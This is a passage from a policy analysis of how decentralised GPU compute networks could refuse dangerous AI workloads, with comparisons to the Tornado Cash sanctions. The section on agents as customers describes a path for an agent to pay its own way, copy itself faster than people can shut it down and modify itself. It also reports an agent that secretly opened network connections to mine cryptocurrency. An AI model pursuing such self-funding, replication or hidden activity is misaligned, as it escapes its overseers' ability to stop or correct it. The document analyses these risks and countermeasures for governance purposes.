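The order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled who could use the models and was willing to obey. No company has that control over an open-weight model. If the Commerce Department sent the same letter to Chutes, the company could block a model on its website, but anyone with a copy could still run it on an Akash machine. Control depends mostly on whether the model's files are public. Anthropic could have switched off Fable 5 just as easily if it had run the model on GPUs rented from an open network, as long as it kept the files secret.

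*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same dependence on cooperation. It rates 20 methods for governing how people use finished models, such as monitoring requests or confirming which model is running. For 15 of them, a large company already uses the underlying technology, but they work reliably only if whoever runs the model cooperates and the user isn't very capable. None is adequate if a powerful state is running the model.

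On an open network, the party running the model may be a stranger with no reason to cooperate. Ansari also notes that further training can remove a model's internal safeguards, while platform controls can survive. That makes gateways more important for open-weight models than for a model like Fable 5, which has its own safeguards. But the ratings are based on evidence from four large vendors, and a second person checked only seven of them, agreeing exactly on five.

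### The case for networks that can't refuse

Some supporters of these networks see the inability to refuse workloads as the main attraction. Allen and colleagues trace this view to a culture that values building without permission and not relying on intermediaries. Own Your Mind counts its decentralisation score towards a network's "Freedom" rating, and gives high marks if the network would still work after any single organisation shut down. Hu and Long express the same idea when they define permissionless compute as compute that no company or jurisdiction has to approve.

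Many of these supporters would profit if the idea caught on. NEAR AI sells access to the uncensored models it defends, and Own Your Mind's publisher holds tokens whose price partly depends on demand for the networks. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims about how well the networks work, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

The order to Anthropic is good evidence for part of that argument. By the company's account, hundreds of millions of people could lose a product overnight because of a minor finding that the government hadn't explained. A business that relied on Fable 5 had no say in the order and could not know how long it would last.

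But being able to switch suppliers is enough to protect that business, and it could switch because the order left all other models available. A network on which nobody can refuse anything would also protect customers who want malware, and it would make well-founded orders as unenforceable as mistaken ones. The supporters' case is strongest for people whom every supplier might turn away under pressure, such as dissidents in a country that controls its cloud companies.

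It is also unclear whether ordinary customers gain much from decentralisation. Allen and colleagues found little evidence comparing the costs of decentralised and central services, according to the University of Bern's summary of their survey. If open networks are no cheaper, a larger share of their customers may be people other companies have refused.

### Agents as customers

In June 2026 io.net began letting AI agents rent GPUs and pay for them through the x402 payment standard with no human involved, according to Own Your Mind. *Self-Sovereign Agent* adds that OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency, so an agent with a wallet can already pay for both the machine and the model it runs on.

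Whether it could keep paying for them is another matter. *Self-Sovereign Agent* sets out four levels of independence. At the first level, a person pays the agent's bills and can stop it by closing an account. The agent reaches the second when it can pay its own way, meaning that

expected income ≥ cost of models, tools, computing, payment fees and failed attempts

At this level, the agent still runs in one place, so its host can shut it down no matter how much money it has. At the third level, it copies itself to other machines, and the group survives if new copies start faster than people can shut down old ones. At the fourth level, it also adapts its own code and methods when conditions change.

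The evidence for even the second level is thin. The paper cites an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. That would leave the agent about $32 for everything else, and the blog posts might not sell as well the following week. In a 2025 test of realistic freelance projects, one of the best agents completed 2.5% to a professional standard, but models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

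In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, agents raised money by issuing their own cryptocurrency tokens, rented protected machines from Phala, and could launch new agents if they raised enough. This showed that software could handle the payments and the rentals. But the money came from people speculating on the tokens, so an agent will struggle to fund itself once they lose interest.

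Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", but the mishaps recorded so far involve agents that people could still stop. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that lost $100,000 when an attacker tricked it. In the most worrying case, reported by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, an agent still on its developers' computers opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

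A provider would find it hard to recognise an agent that had escaped, because a blockchain address doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it. The agent's money might be easier to block. Marino and Juels point out that exchanges, companies that hold customers' wallets, and stablecoin issuers can all block funds. x402 payments use stablecoins, so an issuer could freeze an agent's money, as Centre froze some wallets after the Tornado Cash sanctions. Someone would first have to identify the right wallet, and some issuers and exchanges are much less strict than others.

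Developers can also run an agent inside a TEE, so that the machine's owner can't read the agent's wallet keys or change its instructions. The owner can still switch the machine off, which stops the agent if it has no copy elsewhere.

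## 2026: ways to build refusal into an open network, tested against the sanctions record

The relays and builders that refused Tornado Cash transactions had a fairly easy task. OFAC published the addresses, anyone could read the transactions, and leaving one out cost very little. But their refusals added only about 20 seconds to the average wait for these transactions. Dangerous workloads would usually be harder to recognise, but a compute network would often have much longer to stop them.

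### How an AI job differs from a sanctioned transaction

A relay only had to compare addresses with OFAC's list, and everyone who did so got the same answer. Nobody could publish an equivalent list of dangerous jobs, because the danger often depends on what the customer plans to do with the result. A request for a program that encrypts every file in a folder might come from a clinic protecting its records or from a criminal planning to hold those records for ransom, so two careful providers could disagree about whether the request is dangerous.

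Many providers can't read the prompt, because they are still bidding for the job or because protected hardware hides it from them. Allen and colleagues note that this hardware can also hide the customer's program.

The size of a job is harder to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. That figure comes from cooperative cloud companies. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when several providers share a job, as they would on an open network. The software also cannot detect whether the training is dangerous.

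A network has more time to refuse a training run than a transaction. A transaction only has to get into one block, and after that nobody can undo it, but a training run has to continue for weeks. Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train. In a run that long, a provider that learned on day ten that the work was dangerous could still pull out. The same is true of long-lived agents, but not of a request for malware, which finishes in seconds.

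Refusing a job can also cost a provider more than a builder lost by refusing a transaction. The builder lost a small fee and could fill the space with something else. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a provider with eight GPUs would give up about $2,700 by refusing a week-long job, unless another customer rented the machine. But a government can seize expensive hardware, so the provider has more reason to obey an order.

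But GPU providers rarely have an order to obey. OFAC told Americans exactly which addresses to avoid, and most large block builders still kept including Tornado Cash transactions until a court upheld the sanctions a year later. Nobody has given GPU providers a comparable list of jobs to refuse.

### How many refusals it takes

The effect of refusals depends on the size of the job. Suppose a network has 1,000 providers with eight GPUs each, and 80% of them refuse a job. The 200 willing providers have 1,600 GPUs between them.

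| Size of job | Providers needed | Result if 80% refuse | Refusals needed to block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GPUs | 1 | runs after about five random requests | all 1,000 |
| 512 GPUs | 64 | runs on about a third of the willing GPUs | 937 |
| 4,000 GPUs | 500 | does not fit | 501 |

When 80% of providers refuse the small job, it takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, attempts to run, the same as for an Ethereum transaction at that refusal rate. Just over half of the providers can block the largest job entirely. As more providers refuse, the network loses its largest jobs first.

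Even the 4,000-GPU run might only be delayed. If it needed 30 days on 4,000 GPUs, it would take at least 75 days on the 1,600 willing ones. By comparison, refusal by 80% of Ethereum's block producers delays a transaction by 48 seconds. An extra 45 days would give other people a much better chance to notice the run and object, and would give a government time to contact the owners who haven't refused.

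The example assumes that all providers are the same size. If one willing company brought 4,000 GPUs of its own, the run would go ahead even if every small provider refused. Titan similarly kept Tornado Cash transactions going on Ethereum.

### What a filter does to harmless customers

Suppose a different invented network receives a million jobs, ten of them dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It stops nine or ten dangerous jobs and refuses about 10,000 harmless ones, so the share of refusals that are correct is

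9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

The Flashbots relay achieved a catch rate of roughly 95% with a public list of addresses. A filter that has to judge a customer's purpose would probably do worse. It would also have to cut its false alarms from one harmless job in 100 to about one in 100,000 for half of its refusals to be correct.

If every provider used the same filter, the 10,000 harmless customers it refused would have nowhere else to go. If they could try a second provider whose filter made unrelated mistakes, both would refuse only about 100 of them, but a dangerous job's chance of passing at least one filter would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

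Filters work much better once someone has narrowed the search. Suppose victims' complaints point to accounts that sent 1,000 jobs, including all ten dangerous ones. The same filter would then flag nine or ten dangerous jobs and about ten harmless ones, few enough for a person to review. A network therefore has good reason to set up a way to receive complaints, even if it never screens ordinary jobs.

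### Eight designs

Providers, companies and governments could build refusal into a network in at least eight ways. Some need one company to agree, and others need most of the network or a government to agree.

| Design | Who must agree | Can people still take part without approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider blocklists | each provider separately | yes |
| Gateway screening | the gateway's operator | yes, by dealing directly with providers |
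| Attested filters | the network's developers and most providers | yes, but every job must pass the filter |
| Approved models only | whoever keeps the list, and most providers | yes, but each new model needs approval |
| Penalties on deposits | most of the network | yes, if they can afford a deposit |
| Customer-identity rules | a government, and the companies it regulates | not for jobs the rule covers |
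| Payment freezes | the company that issues the currency | yes, but not with frozen money |
| Controls in the chips | chipmakers, and probably a government | only if the chip's controls allow the job |

### Blocklists and gateways

If a provider uses a blocklist, its software checks each request against the list before bidding on it. The list might contain customers' payment addresses or the fingerprints of particular model files. Each provider picks its own list.

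Keeping a list up to date takes work. Even Flashbots, which had only one official list to follow, fell months behind. A compute provider might have to follow several lists, written by governments and security groups that disagree.

The sanctions record strongly suggests that a customer whose single query is refused under a blocklist will find another provider. Blocklists are more likely to stop a large training run, which a bare majority of providers could block in the example above. Some owners will also want a blocklist to keep their own machines from helping, whatever other owners do.

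Gateway screening should affect more customers with fewer decisions. The gateway can check accounts and payments, filter any prompts it can read, and suspend a customer after a complaint. Screening would probably deter casual customers more than determined ones, as with the loss of Tornado Cash's website.

Large AI companies already do most of this. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90. The same paper tests each control against 12 kinds of opponent: developers, companies running models, users, and people who retrain models, each at three levels of ability. Filtering a model's output was adequate against two of the 12, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. Limiting each customer's usage was adequate against two and partly adequate against four, and did not apply to the rest. Usage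 limits depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer, which is difficult on a network where anyone can create new keys.

Gateway screening gives a few companies the power that relays had in 2022, which is a serious worry if customers have no other practical way to reach providers. A gateway could ease that worry by publishing its rules, giving reasons for each refusal and hearing appeals. Those steps would also help harmless customers whom its filter had refused.

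### Filters inside protected hardware

A filter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) checks each prompt before passing it to the model. The network sends jobs only to machines whose attestation shows that the filter is running.

Open networks are ahead of the big cloud companies in offering attested inference. Phala and NEAR AI already sell it. Ansari found that none of the four large vendors offered it through its ordinary programming interface, and expected it to take two to three years to reach customers that way. Ethereum also uses similar hardware, and Allen and colleagues say that nearly half of its blocks now come from builders' systems that use trusted computing.

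If all providers ran the same attested filter, the network would come close to network-level refusal. The developers would have to put the requirement in the network's software, and most providers would have to accept it and own suitable hardware. Providers who disagreed could leave and start a network without the filter, as Ethereum's users could in principle choose a different version of its software.

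On Ethereum, the relays and builders, which could see inside the blocks, faced the pressure to refuse. With an attested filter, providers could truthfully say that they can't read the prompts, so governments would instead pressure the people who write and update the filter. A malware filter could later be changed to detect political speech, and the attestation would still confirm that it was running correctly.

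Publishing the filter's code would let outsiders spot such a change, but it wouldn't help a harmless customer whose prompt the filter had refused. Nobody else could read the prompt to judge the complaint. The customer could choose to show the prompt to a reviewer, which would give up some privacy, but only after a refusal.

An attested filter also suits inference better than GPU rental, because someone who rents a machine to run their own program might have no model for the filter to sit in front of. To cover rentals, the network would have to control which programs can run.

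### A list of approved models

A network could instead run only models on an approved list. In Lin and Zhang's design, the customer already names a model and each provider publishes the models it will run, so the gateway could drop any request for a model that isn't on the approved list. A network like HadAgent, which reruns prompts to catch cheating, could use the same check to enforce the list, because a provider that secretly used a different model would usually return a different answer.

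An approved list is safer than a blocklist when nobody updates it. Flashbots' out-of-date blocklist let newly sanctioned addresses through. An out-of-date list of approved models would keep out all new models, whether harmless or dangerous. But an approved list gives whoever keeps it power over every developer who wants to use the network.

A list of favoured models would break Buterin's first rule of neutrality, which is not to name particular people or outcomes. It would be better to publish a safety test and admit any model that passes. Everyone would then face the same rule, though developers would still argue about the test and customers could misuse a model that passed it.

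Anyone could still supply or buy computing power on such a network, but only approved models could run on it. Networks that rent out whole machines would lose most of their purpose, since their customers pay to run whatever code they like. NEAR AI's models with weakened safeguards also show that some customers want what a strict list would exclude. If Ethereum is a guide, at least one provider would serve them on principle, for money, or both.

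### Taking a provider's deposit

A network could make each provider put down a deposit and keep part of it if the provider ran a forbidden job. This would be the reverse of FOCIL, Ethereum's abandoned plan to punish builders for leaving out transactions.

The deposit would have to be large enough to meet Lin and Zhang's condition for preventing cheating, *p* × *d* × (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*, where *g* is what the provider earns from the forbidden job. In their example, a verifier checks about one job in 6,300. If it recognises 95% of the forbidden jobs it checks, the provider needs about 6,600 times the job's price at stake. That is about $6,600 for a $1 query and $18 million for the $2,700 rental. Checking one large rental in ten would reduce the $18 million to about $28,000.

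False alarms would then cost honest providers money. A busy provider in the example faces 0.32 checks a day, so a 1% error rate would produce a false accusation about every ten months. Someone would have to hear appeals before the network took any of the provider's money.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) proposes one way to organise such judgements without a central authority. Software, language models and human experts vote on whether a model's reasoning is sound, under a scheme that rewards honest reviewers and makes malicious ones lose money. The paper proves that the scheme reaches the right result even if up to 30% of participants are hostile, given its assumptions about the others. In tests it was 72.4% accurate. Although the scheme judges reasoning rather than whether a job is dangerous, that accuracy would be far too low to justify confiscating people's deposits.

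Ethereum confiscates deposits only for offences that anyone can prove. A compute network could do the same by penalising providers only for running a model whose fingerprint is on a published list. A fingerprint match is much less open to dispute than a customer's purpose. The network's participants would still need to agree on the list and the penalty, which could be as slow as the work on FOCIL.

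### Knowing who the customer is

Customer-identity rules make a compute company check who is renting its machines. They work best for large jobs, because a training run involves a lot of money and few customers. Ansari notes that inference would be much harder to cover, since companies receive huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an earlier proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for minimal checks. A provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, without ever looking at their code or data, and gets a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. For this to work across an open network, providers would have to share their totals. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

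The US has several relevant rules and bills, but no general duty to identify everyone who rents a GPU. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered US cloud companies and their foreign resellers, would have come closest. According to the law firm Blank Rome, companies would verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict or ban certain foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that other industries already had similar identity checks.

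The November 2026 licence rule for data centres serving companies from China and other restricted countries is narrower. It covers only "significant" amounts of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster. That probably excludes someone renting out a single machine at home, but it is less clear how the rule applies to a network whose providers each supply a little. The rule also makes it harder for some providers to get chips, because it requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters.

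Congress has also considered letting BIS require licences for remote use of export-controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant these powers, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The definition would matter a lot to open networks, where different people may own the chips, run the gateway and run the scheduler.

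The EU's AI Act puts its main duties tied to computing power on developers. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Ansari points out that this threshold covers training but not inference. It therefore doesn't require a GPU provider to check a customer who only wants to run a model.

The largest open training run, Covenant-72B, also fell below the EU threshold, using about a twentieth of that amount of computing power. If the 1,600 willing GPUs in the invented network were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of full speed, they would need about six months to reach the threshold. If many people together trained a model that reached it, regulators might struggle to decide who the developer was. They would also have to rely on the participants' own figures, because Ansari found that none of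 the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check reported computing power.

Like the sanctions on Tornado Cash, identity rules would probably both change companies' behaviour and drive away many lawful customers. Dissidents who rent GPUs anonymously have even more reason than most customers to avoid showing a passport.

A rule that applied only to large jobs would spare most of these people. The rest might be helped by the kind of cryptographic proof that Charlie used to withdraw from Tornado Cash, which would let a customer show that a trusted organisation had checked their identity without revealing their name to the provider. Jobs that required this proof would no longer be permissionless, because someone would have to approve the customer first.

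### Freezing the payment

A stablecoin issuer can freeze the coins in a wallet without asking anyone on the compute network, and providers stop the work when the payments stop. If an agent pays for its own compute, a freeze would stop every copy that depends on the blocked wallet.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds quickly, but they don't always agree on when to do it. After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash, Centre froze its wallets and Tether declined to. Networks that take payment in their own cryptocurrency have no equivalent company to ask for a freeze.

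A freeze could also hurt an innocent provider. In Lin and Zhang's design, providers wait several days for payment, so the money could be frozen after they had finished the work. Issuers could avoid this by freezing only what remained in the customer's own wallet. They could also limit the harm from a mistaken freeze by releasing the money after a set time unless a court extended the freeze.

### Controls in the chips

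Controls built into the chip would remain in place if a GPU's owner left the network. Under every other design, an owner who leaves can run any workload.

The simplest kind would show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The US chip industry's trade group called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track chips.

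The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Secretary up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections. By 9 December the bill was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was expected to vote within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

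The same package would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Covenant-72B required participants to have Blackwell chips, so a sales ban could limit who joins similar runs. Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls still matter for decentralised training, because the new methods reduce communication between chips but not the number of chips needed. But neither a sales ban nor a location check can detect a dangerous job on a chip in a permitted location.

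A more ambitious control would count a chip's calculations and stop the chip when it had used up its allowance. Ansari describes a proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, all of which would need a valid licence to let the chip continue. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another proposal puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. This design would be easier to protect physically, but the whole control would fail if that processor failed.

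Nobody had built a working prototype of these controls when the paper came out in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common, so they would be common by roughly 2031 to 2034 at the earliest. Older chips without the controls would still be in use then. The paper also warns that governments have limited time to act, because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

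If it worked, this would be the closest thing to network-level refusal for a large training run. A run that lost its licence would stop on every covered machine, whether or not the owners agreed. But a counter couldn't distinguish malware from medical work, so it would do little about a single dangerous query.

A licence check built into chips would also give one organisation control over a huge number of machines. Relays had similar influence over Ethereum's validators in 2022, but validators could disconnect from them, while chip owners couldn't disconnect the check. A government might use it against rivals, and a thief who stole the licensing keys might be able to switch off chips in hospitals and laboratories.

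Designers could reduce these risks by requiring several independent organisations to agree before any shutdown, and by requiring licences only for very large jobs. Ansari argues that the chips wouldn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors could detect tampering. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. Inspectors would still need to find the chips, which is much easier when thousands of them are in one data centre than when they are spread across thousands of homes.
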